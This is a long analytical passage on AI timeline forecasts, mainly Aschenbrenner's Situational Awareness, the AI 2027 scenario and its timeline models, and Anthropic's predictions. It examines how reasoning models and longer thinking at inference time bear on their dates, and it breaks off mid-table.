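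Timing is harder to judge because Kokotajlo's forecast is the only one of these with a date, and there is no comparable prediction from forecasters with long timelines. If they had expected longer thinking to matter only in the 2030s, its arrival in 2024 would have counted against them. In 2021, Kokotajlo invited critics to write their own year-by-year stories so that people could make this comparison. His success is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously, but only weak evidence that short timelines in general are correct.

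Reasoning models did give a clear reason to move the date earlier to anyone relying on a forecast like Cotra's, which counts only training and algorithms and so leaves out a substitute for training. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The two or three orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible would then probably move the date about two to three years earlier. The correction applies only once, and the resulting AI would be expensive to use. A larger change would require RL to keep extending what longer thinking can do, and none of the five forecasts estimated how far that could go.

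## Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A former OpenAI employee, he gave longer thinking a larger part in his argument than earlier forecasters had, suggesting how developers might achieve it and estimating how much it would help. Readers can compare these expectations with the results since o1's release.

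### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner begins by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. Between the two, developers used more computing power and found better algorithms. They also removed obstacles that kept models from using abilities they already had, which he calls unhobbling. He expects all three trends to continue.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
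|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

*Situational Awareness* argues that about five more orders of magnitude of effective compute should bring another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, resulting in AI that outperforms people with PhDs. With further "unhobbling", or changes that let models use more of their existing abilities, the chatbot would become an agent that a company could take on like a new employee.

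Aschenbrenner's best guess of five OOMs in four years is a little higher than his own trends imply. He estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an OOM a year, which adds up to four OOMs in four years. To reach five, developers would need the larger increase in compute he projects, which means a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. Without it, his forecast would come true about a year late.

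Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of the total because he finds it hard to express in the same units. He judges its importance from examples. In one, human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without that training. In another, GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's agent tasks as a base model, 20% after the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better post-training and tools. He concludes that unhobbling has mattered at least roughly as much as the other two sources.

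### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner used to doubt short timelines because it seemed arbitrary to single out one decade. He now thinks people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years. He expects effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, even at its best, delivered 1 to 1.5 in a decade.

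Aschenbrenner doesn't think AI progress can continue at this pace. By 2030 the largest clusters may cost up to $1 trillion, close to the most that companies or countries can afford. Developers will have finished adapting chips to AI, and most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so. He writes that if the 2020s don't produce AGI, it may be a long way off.

Several of his recommendations depend on this timing. He wants AI companies to protect their methods and model weights from Chinese spies, and researchers to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both become urgent if AGI is three years away and superintelligence perhaps a year after that. He also expects some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. If AGI didn't arrive until the 2040s, most secrets stolen in 2025 would probably be obsolete, and governments would have far longer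 to prepare.

### The shortage of text

The main threat that Aschenbrenner sees to his forecast is a shortage of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds more than 100 trillion, but only about 30 trillion remain after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can reuse text, though the benefit shrinks to nothing after about 16 passes. (Aschenbrenner thought the limit was a good deal closer than Villalobos and colleagues did, with their estimate of 400 trillion useful tokens.)

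Aschenbrenner writes that without a new approach, AI would plateau despite the massive investment. He sees "a very real chance" of this, in which case language models might still matter as much as the internet without becoming AGI.

Aschenbrenner expects developers to get past the limited supply of training text. A language model skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, tries some problems, fails and tries again. He argues that models could learn more from the same text if developers trained them more like the student. His other example is AlphaGo, which first imitated expert players and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Language models had completed only the imitation step, and he calls finding their equivalent of self-play a key research problem.

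Aschenbrenner's evidence that developers would succeed is their past record, their new incentive to work on the problem, and the confidence of people in the industry, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The companies kept their research secret, so readers couldn't check whether that confidence was justified.

RL on checkable problems looks much like the second step, and its success made a complete stall less likely. But practising algebra can't teach a model facts it has never read, and RL may depend heavily on what the base model can already do. Reasoning models offered a way to keep progressing when text was scarce, but they didn't show that larger pretraining runs would keep improving models.

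### The test-time compute overhang

Aschenbrenner argues that a scientist who could think about a hard problem for only five minutes would never make a breakthrough. He thought GPT-4 was similarly limited, because it could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought. He calls the unused potential of longer thinking a "test-time compute overhang". The table shows how he converts tokens into working time.

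| Tokens | Equivalent human work | Extra thinking compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

"Situational Awareness" assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 6,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 a week. One million tokens is then 167 hours of thought, or about a month of work, so "several months" requires several million tokens.

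In 2024, models with long context windows could read a million tokens but couldn't write anything close to that without getting stuck or going off course. Aschenbrenner attributed this to the scarcity of training data from the internet that records a person's full thought process during a month-long project, including mistakes and how the person corrected them. He suspected that models already had most of the necessary ability, and that "a small amount of RL" might teach them to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions.

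Aschenbrenner estimates the value of four more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of thinking using Jones's Hex experiments, in which 1.2 OOMs of search could replace one OOM of training. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives 3.3, which he rounds down to 3 OOMs of training. He compares this gain to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses a less favourable rate, in which it takes 1,000 times the inference compute to match 100 times the training. That is 1.5 OOMs for each OOM of training, so four OOMs of thinking would replace 2.7. (Ord credits this rate to Jones and Epoch AI, but Jones's own rate gives about 225 times the inference. The figure of 1,000 is at the upper end of Epoch AI's range for tasks that need reasoning in steps.)

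The choice between these two rates makes little difference. Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow by about one order of magnitude a year, so longer thinking would save 3.3 years at Jones's rate and 2.7 at Ord's, a gap of eight months.

How far inference compute can keep replacing training compute matters much more. Jones searched at most 512 positions per move, only 2.7 OOMs above the minimum of one. Villalobos and Atkinson extended his work and found that search could efficiently replace at most 1.6 OOMs of training. They also studied generating many answers and picking the best. When answers were hard to check, this method replaced only one OOM of training, and further attempts added little.

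| Assumption | Training replaced by 4 OOMs of thinking | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's rate holds throughout | 3.3 OOMs | 2,200 |
| Aschenbrenner's rounded figure | 3 OOMs | 1,000 |
| Ord's rate holds throughout | 2.7 OOMs | 460 |
| The exchange stops where it did in Hex | At most 1.6 OOMs | 40 |
| Answers are expensive to check | About 1 OOM | 10 |

Villalobos and Atkinson found useful exchanges beyond four OOMs of inference only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as formal proofs and code with automatic tests. Aschenbrenner's estimate is therefore plausible for those tasks, but optimistic for a month of ordinary office work, where checking the result can take days. However, the limits in the last two rows come from older methods, and he was betting that RL would let models use much more thinking than those methods allowed.

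The first reasoning models provide a rough test of the exchange rate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o and estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on three mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from around 10 times the pretraining. In an example from Ord, RL allowed a model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A 30-fold increase in thinking should be worth about 17 times the training at Jones's rate and 10 times at Ord's. Epoch AI's estimate is too imprecise to rule out either rate, particularly since it also includes any gains from RL that didn't come from longer chains of thought. It does show that the first models delivered about one of the three OOMs Aschenbrenner had hoped for, with a good part of the extra thinking still to come.

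### How the forecast compares with o1 and o3

OpenAI used RL to teach o1 to correct its mistakes and try other approaches, as Aschenbrenner had suggested. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also supports his guess that a small amount of RL would be enough to start with, since the RL took only 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining the base model.

Aschenbrenner expected agents capable of weeks of independent work by the end of 2027, but otherwise didn't say when developers would get models to think for longer. At the time, the best model scored about 60% on the GPQA science test and experts about 80%. He expected models to reach expert level within a generation or two. Six months later, o3 scored 88%, but it did so by reasoning for longer, not through the larger pretraining runs central to his forecast.

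Aschenbrenner's prediction is less impressive if he already knew what OpenAI was working on. He says he used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He complains that models don't think before they speak, and adds in a footnote that people are working on it. Someone who expected long timelines and had heard the same gossip could have made the same prediction.

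The number of tokens also grew quickly. R1-Zero's answers reached the second row of Aschenbrenner's table, and o3's attempts at the ARC-AGI puzzles, at about 56,000 tokens each, reached the third. At its high setting, o3 used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which is beyond the last row, but that total was spread over a thousand separate attempts, and Aschenbrenner had in mind one long, coherent effort.

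Those puzzles also show a weakness in Aschenbrenner's conversion from tokens to working time. Ord says his ten-year-old can solve them in about four minutes, which is 400 tokens at Aschenbrenner's rate. o3 used 140 times as many tokens in a single attempt. Puzzles this easy for people are an extreme case, but a model that generates as many tokens as a person would think in a day hasn't necessarily done as much work as that person would.

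This affects the price of AI labour. In his footnotes, Aschenbrenner puts the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, at about $0.03 per thousand tokens. At that price, an AI worker using 6,000 tokens an hour would cost 18 cents an hour, so he had little reason to worry that long thinking would be expensive. A worker that needed 140 times as many tokens would cost about $25 an hour.

It also matters for his account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence. He calculates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. If each used 140 times as many tokens, the same chips would support only about 700,000. That is still vastly more than the few hundred researchers at a leading company, and cheaper models would raise the number again, but the estimate of 100 million is far less secure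 than it appears.

There is much less evidence that longer thinking has let models complete month-long projects. Aschenbrenner imagined an agent that would work independently for weeks, use tools, consult colleagues and return finished work. METR's time horizons have grown mostly on tasks that a computer can score, and models produced nothing useful when METR gave them the open-ended task of designing AI evaluations. That is only one task, however, and Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

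Aschenbrenner had already included an advance like o1 in his forecast, so o1 gave him less reason to move his date than it gave people who hadn't expected such an advance, though he said that unlocking longer thinking might bring AGI even earlier. He also wrote that progress could stop at "expert chatbots" if unhobbling failed, and o1 made that failure less likely.

### Checks and criticisms

In June 2025, one reader compared the essay's numbers with public data and found that they mostly held up. The reader projected training compute forward from GPT-4 at half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above this projection, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were a third to half an OOM below it. Algorithmic progress seemed to be adding about half an OOM a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. Investment was slightly ahead of the forecast,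 and revenue was several months behind. The largest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the 300,000 that Aschenbrenner's trend implied.

OpenAI fell further behind the trend in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Staying on trend would have required about 16 times GPT-4's training compute by then, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times GPT-4's.

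Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling in addition to his five OOMs. If o1 counts towards that unhobbling, it can't also make up for the missing pretraining, even though the gain from reasoning models, about one OOM, is larger than the shortfall.

The same reader estimated that unhobbling was adding about 0.56 OOMs a year, but this figure is hard to take seriously. The evidence includes R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME mathematics exam, which the reader counts as a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute because the score rose 4.5-fold. A ratio of scores doesn't measure a gain in compute, because a model that starts at 15.6% can't raise its score more than 6.4 times, however much pretraining it would take to match the improvement.

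A critic who doubts that AGI is near objected more broadly that Aschenbrenner's OOMs are a made-up unit, because he puts physical compute, better algorithms and unhobbling on one scale and then treats it as a measure of intelligence. Another reader replied that one can count the arithmetic steps in a training run and measure how much training a better algorithm saves, but accepted that the figures for unhobbling are loose.

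Even the gains from unhobbling can be measured to some extent, so "unmeasurable" is too strong. Researchers can estimate how much extra pretraining would produce the same score, as Davidson and colleagues did in 2023 and Epoch AI did for o1. But each estimate applies to a particular benchmark. A technique may improve a model's mathematics as much as ten times the compute would, without improving its poetry at all, so no single number of OOMs describes how much closer unhobbling has brought models to doing a researcher's job. The critic is right that the last step of the forecast, which translates OOMs into a kind of employee, rests on an analogy with children growing up.

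The critic also argues that the idea of hobbling protects the forecast from contrary evidence. If GPT-4 fails at something a high-school student can do, Aschenbrenner can say that the model has the intelligence but can't yet use it. That would be a serious problem if nobody could test for hidden ability, but sometimes researchers can. Yue and colleagues found such ability in base models by giving them many attempts at each problem, and RL mostly made it more reliable. For mathematics and programming, "unhobbling" is quite a good description of what RL did.

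It describes learning less well. The critic points out that a preschooler can work out what they don't know and learn it, and that neither longer reasoning nor better prompting gives a model that ability. Aschenbrenner himself lists the lack of long-term memory among the ways models are still hobbled, and compares GPT-4 to a new employee who arrived five minutes ago. He expected that a model could get around this by reading all the company's documents at the start of a job. If a month-long project requires learning throughout, more thinking time alone won't be enough.

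### What Aschenbrenner has said since

Aschenbrenner spoke at Stanford on 30 September 2024, 18 days after o1-preview came out. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) repeats the essay's summary, including AGI by 2027. The organisers may have copied that summary, so the abstract is only weak evidence that o1 did not change his date.

That November he launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund grew from about $100 million to over $4 billion by the start of 2026 and roughly tenfold again by June, then lost 65% in the third quarter. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* profile that credits him with several correct forecasts, including enormous spending on AI infrastructure, trouble for traditional software companies and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual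 tasks. The fund made much of its money by buying shares in data-centre suppliers and betting against software companies. Those trades could pay off whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, so his returns are weak evidence of when it will arrive.

In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI could make roughly three years of progress in 2027. His main reason, as Faisal describes it, is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. In 2024 he expected the dramatic acceleration to follow AGI, once AI could do a researcher's whole job. He now sees it beginning earlier, and his argument now depends much less on how long a model can think. He has a large financial interest in investors believing his prediction.

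Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), an article from a Bulgarian news site, says the letter places AGI between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. If that second-hand summary is accurate, his predicted date is at most a year later than before. The article also reports that he told the *New Yorker* that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life feels at all normal.

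## AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025, less than four months after OpenAI announced o3. In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors already knew about reasoning models when they finished the story, so the arrival of those models was an input to their forecast and can't count as a successful prediction.

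### The story's date and the forecasters' medians

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition doesn't require the AI to decide which experiments are worth running.

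The supplement gives results from two models, then overall forecasts that allow for factors outside the models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Median, time-horizon model | Median, benchmark model | Overall median | Overall 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
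| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of the overall medians is 2027. The scenario shows roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely date, and their medians are somewhat later, according to its first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put 60% on later years.

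Kokotajlo has explained that he originally set the story in 2027 because that was his median for AGI. He based it partly on a rough early version of the benchmark model and partly on arguments about how much companies would gain by scaling up RL for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the authors decided that rewriting the story would take too long and change little. The story's date was therefore based partly on the belief that RL would scale, and it was chosen before the published models existed.

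### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simpler of the two models extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

The forecasters disagreed widely about how long that is. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours. Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours. He thought six months would be enough on real work. He chose a longer time on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR didn't compare the models with the very best engineers.

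For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. They also gave a probability of 40% to 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

Reaching Jurkovic's target from a time horizon of 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes about 16.3. The table shows the resulting dates, counting from March 2025, for doubling times of 4.5 months, which the forecasters used, and 7 months, which METR had measured since 2019.

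| Target | First doubling | All doublings take equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 4.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 250 hours | 7 months | January 2031 | December 2028 |
| 20,000 hours | 4.5 months | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 20,000 hours | 7 months | September 2034 | December 2029 |

If all doublings take equally long, the faster doubling time makes the date two years earlier for the lower target and almost three and a half years earlier for the higher one. Making each doubling shorter than the last has a similar effect, and also makes the choice of target matter much less. If these shortening doublings start at 4.5 months, a target 80 times as long delays the coder by only eight months.

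The full model also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems than they have released. It then speeds up the whole process to reflect AI's growing help with AI research.

Reasoning models affect this forecast mainly through the doubling time. The starting value of 4.5 months is a compromise between METR's long-run figure and the much faster growth METR had measured since 2024, when companies began to scale up RL. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited this speed-up as one reason to expect doublings to keep getting shorter, and mentioned agent training as a possible cause. One observation therefore supported two of the model's most influential assumptions. METR had warned that this training might give only a one-time boost, in which case the starting rate would be too fast and the trend wouldn't speed up.

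### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

Lifland put more weight on the second model, which begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks. People who worked on them for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. A score of 1.5 would roughly match the best human. An extrapolation of past scores had AI reaching that level in 2026.

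An AI with that score would still be far from a superhuman coder, so the forecasters estimated how many more months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
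| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These central estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The sum of the medians isn't exactly the median of the total, because each estimate has a long upper tail. The simulation then shortens these times, on the assumption that AI speeds up research in the meantime.

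The third row matters most for reasoning models, because RL had worked best where a computer could check the answer. Jurkovic thought skills learned on such problems might well carry over to less clearly defined work. Lifland expected this too, but he had repeatedly seen benchmark scores rise faster than practical usefulness. He worried that models might keep improving on checkable tasks through trial and error, which fails when nobody supplies a test. His 80% range for this gap runs from under a month to nearly four years.

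The cost row covers the worry that long thinking makes capable AI too expensive to use. Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with the necessary skills would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer. Both he and Lifland expected this to take about half a year, because the price of a given level of performance had been falling fast. Lifland later found a mistake in his calculation and said the correct method would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 from another.

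### Longer thinking as training material

In the story, OpenBrain's progress in early 2027 depends partly on a method called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, the company gets better answers from a model by letting it think for much longer or by running many copies together. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less compute. It then repeats both steps with the new model.

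Some invented prices show why this would matter. Suppose an ordinary answer costs $0.10, and an answer with 100 times as much thinking costs $10. Generating a million of the better answers as training material costs $10 million. If the new model can produce equally good answers for $0.10, each use saves $9.90, and the company recovers the $10 million after about a million uses.

The second cycle saves more. Without retraining, another hundredfold increase in thinking would raise the price to $1,000 an answer. If the company retrains the model, it pays $10 for each new training example, and its customers still pay $0.10 an answer. The company pays for the extra thinking once, during training, so nobody has to pay for it at every use, and the next cycle starts from a better model.

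Ord described this loop, using AlphaGo Zero as his example. He was unsure whether it would work for general reasoning, which may help explain why reasoning models widened his range of dates in both directions. If the loop works, the high price of long thinking is temporary and progress could become explosive; otherwise, users keep paying that price.

The loop can fail at either step. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can check whether a longer search found better moves. A company that asks a model to think for a week about a research plan has no such test, and could train the next model on confident mistakes. Distillation can also fail to shorten the reasoning. DeepSeek made R1 partly by having an earlier version write many solutions and retraining on the good ones, which resembles one cycle of the loop. But those solutions included long reasoning, so R1 learned to reason at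 length, and its users still paid for it.

Yue and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution about the loop in AI 2027, which depends on each new model reaching better answers than the last when it thinks for longer. RL made their small model much more reliable on the first attempt, turning some of the benefit of repeated attempts into a lasting gain. But the model then solved slightly fewer problems in 256 attempts, so a second cycle that relied on repeated attempts would have had less to learn from.

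Neither timeline model includes the loop as a separate factor. If the loop worked, time horizons would double faster and costs would fall sooner.

### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the timeline models, aimed mainly at the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Under that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, in December 2028, regardless of the initial horizon. When one reader changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast is hard to defend as an extrapolation of AI progress because it depends so little on what AI can do today.

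titotal also argued that the evidence didn't favour this curve over others. The faster growth since 2024 might be a blip, or a lasting change to a new but constant rate. To illustrate the problem, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also tested the model by running it backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. titotal also noticed that the code for the benchmark model didn't use the RE-Bench extrapolation. The forecasters had entered their own dates, which they said the extrapolation had informed.

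The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which attributes most of the model's poor fit with the past to a bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research. With Lifland's figures, AI should have multiplied the speed of progress by 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

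The authors admitted that their reasoning about the curve was underdeveloped when they published it, and that one supporting argument in a footnote was flawed. But they stood by the assumption, and said they should have put more weight on doubling times getting shorter. METR measures tasks by how long people need for them, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which a steady exponential never reaches. They also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because very long tasks all rely on the same abilities to plan and correct mistakes.

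This is a reasonable argument that doublings must shorten eventually, if AI is going to surpass people at everything. It doesn't show that they had begun to shorten by 2025, or that 10% is the right amount, and the forecast for the next few years depends on both. The authors also defended publishing an imperfect model, since people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines and the alternative is intuition alone. That is fair, but the dates are then best read as the forecasters' judgements worked through in detail, with only modest support from data.

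### Four revisions

The forecasters revised their models four times between May 2025 and August 2026. From December 2025 they mainly forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so the median forecasts for the two aren't directly comparable.

| Revision | Effect on the date | Main modelling changes | Main new evidence |
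|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 15–18 months later | Diminishing returns to research | None listed |
| December 2025 | About 3–5 years later | Less help from AI before full automation; limits on compute for experiments | 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected |
| April 2026 | Earlier | – | Time horizons doubled faster |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Forecasts from coding speed-ups and revenue added | Surveys of engineers; company revenue |

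In May 2025, Lifland made seven changes in response to Johnson's feedback. The largest accounted for each software improvement taking more research than the last, and it added 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast and 8 to the benchmark model's. Lifland also let doubling times start shrinking later in some simulations, which added another 5 months to the time-horizon model's forecast. He attributed none of the changes to a new AI model's performance.

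The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier models. With Lifland's central estimates, its date for a superhuman coder was December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old time-horizon model that assumed each doubling would take less time than the last. About two of the five added years came from expecting AI to help less before it can fully automate coding. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about one year, and so did accounting for the compute that experiments need. Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the remaining year.

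Only 0.6 of the five years came directly from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The leading models on METR's chart were by then reasoning models, so the slower growth was evidence about their progress, and it pointed to a later date. The comparison left out the 50% horizon, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The AI Futures Project said improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

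New evidence about the models played a larger part in April 2026, when the project lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. The faster trend supports a shorter timeline whatever its cause, but it doesn't by itself show whether RL, longer thinking or something else produced it.

In its August 2026 revision, the project relied less on time horizons and favoured coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to 20. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the simple version of the forecast tracks the part above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028 for the automated coder.

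Anthropic's surveys of its own employees imply much faster growth, with uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate, partly because the latest survey followed an unusually strong model and partly because he deferred to colleagues who expected slower growth. The employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, coding uplift is closer to what the forecast requires than a time horizon is, and it doesn't depend on what made the models better.

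### If longer thinking had produced the gains

After the December revision, a reader suggested that recent progress might be temporary because it came from methods that were cheap only at first. One of the model's authors replied that a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from inference-time scaling, and that he would have used a longer doubling time if he had thought a lot of them had.

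His evidence was a METR chart of performance against the number of tokens used. GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 exceeded two hours, so no practical amount of extra thinking would have let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on the longer tasks. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was a better model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better pretraining and how much from RL that trained GPT-5 to use long thinking. Ord's estimate of that split is less favourable.

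The author also thought that results that are expensive at first usually become cheap quickly. He pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Anthropic's Sonnet model from two months earlier to reach a similarly high score on SWE-bench Verified. The project's definition of an automated coder also includes efficiency, so an AI that could do the work only at enormous cost wouldn't meet it.

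Kokotajlo gave more weight to the possibility that the speed-up was temporary. In December he wrote that the rapid growth since 2024 probably came from companies scaling up RL, and that they couldn't continue at the same pace once RL made up most of their training compute. He expected growth to return towards its long-run average. He also leaned against treating the speed-up as a sign that doublings were getting shorter, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expected to follow such a curve.

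He calculated that if all doublings take equally long, his own forecast for an automated coder would be 2030 using the four-month doubling time of the RL period, and 2034 using his estimate of the longer-run trend.

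## Anthropic's outlook

In March 2025 Anthropic, which trains reasoning models, told the US government that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. Anthropic already expected rapid progress before reasoning models appeared, so those models may have contributed little to its forecast.

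### The forecast in 2023

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI could start to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution "perhaps in the coming decade". A footnote bases this estimate on growth in compute. GPT-3 used about 250 times more compute than GPT-2, and the best models of early 2023 used about 50 times more than GPT-3. Anthropic expected a further thousandfold increase over five years, and many of its staff felt that such a jump could bring human-level performance on most tasks. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at over 10%.

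A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and used roughly ten times as much compute, so the largest runs were growing a little more slowly than Anthropic had expected. The calculation did not include better algorithms or account separately for RL or longer thinking.

Anthropic listed logical reasoning among the possible obstacles that AI had already overcome. It discussed training models by trial and error to reach correct outcomes mainly as a safety concern, and hoped that developers could reward a good process instead. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning that led to them, the approach Anthropic had hoped to avoid.

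### From "could" to "we expect"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats the definition. Powerful AI would:

- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing
- use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can
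- complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to
- control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer
- run as millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed
- let those copies work separately or together

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is a much higher standard than *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder, which only has to write software. It also requires millions of copies, so a model that was clever enough could still fail to qualify if it had to think at great length, because each copy would need too much compute.

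In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave the White House a shorter version of the definition. This version left out the number and speed of the copies, and required ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners. The prediction's wording also varied between documents.

| Date | Document | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer |
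| January 2025 | Amodei's essay on DeepSeek | "most likely" in 2026–2027 |
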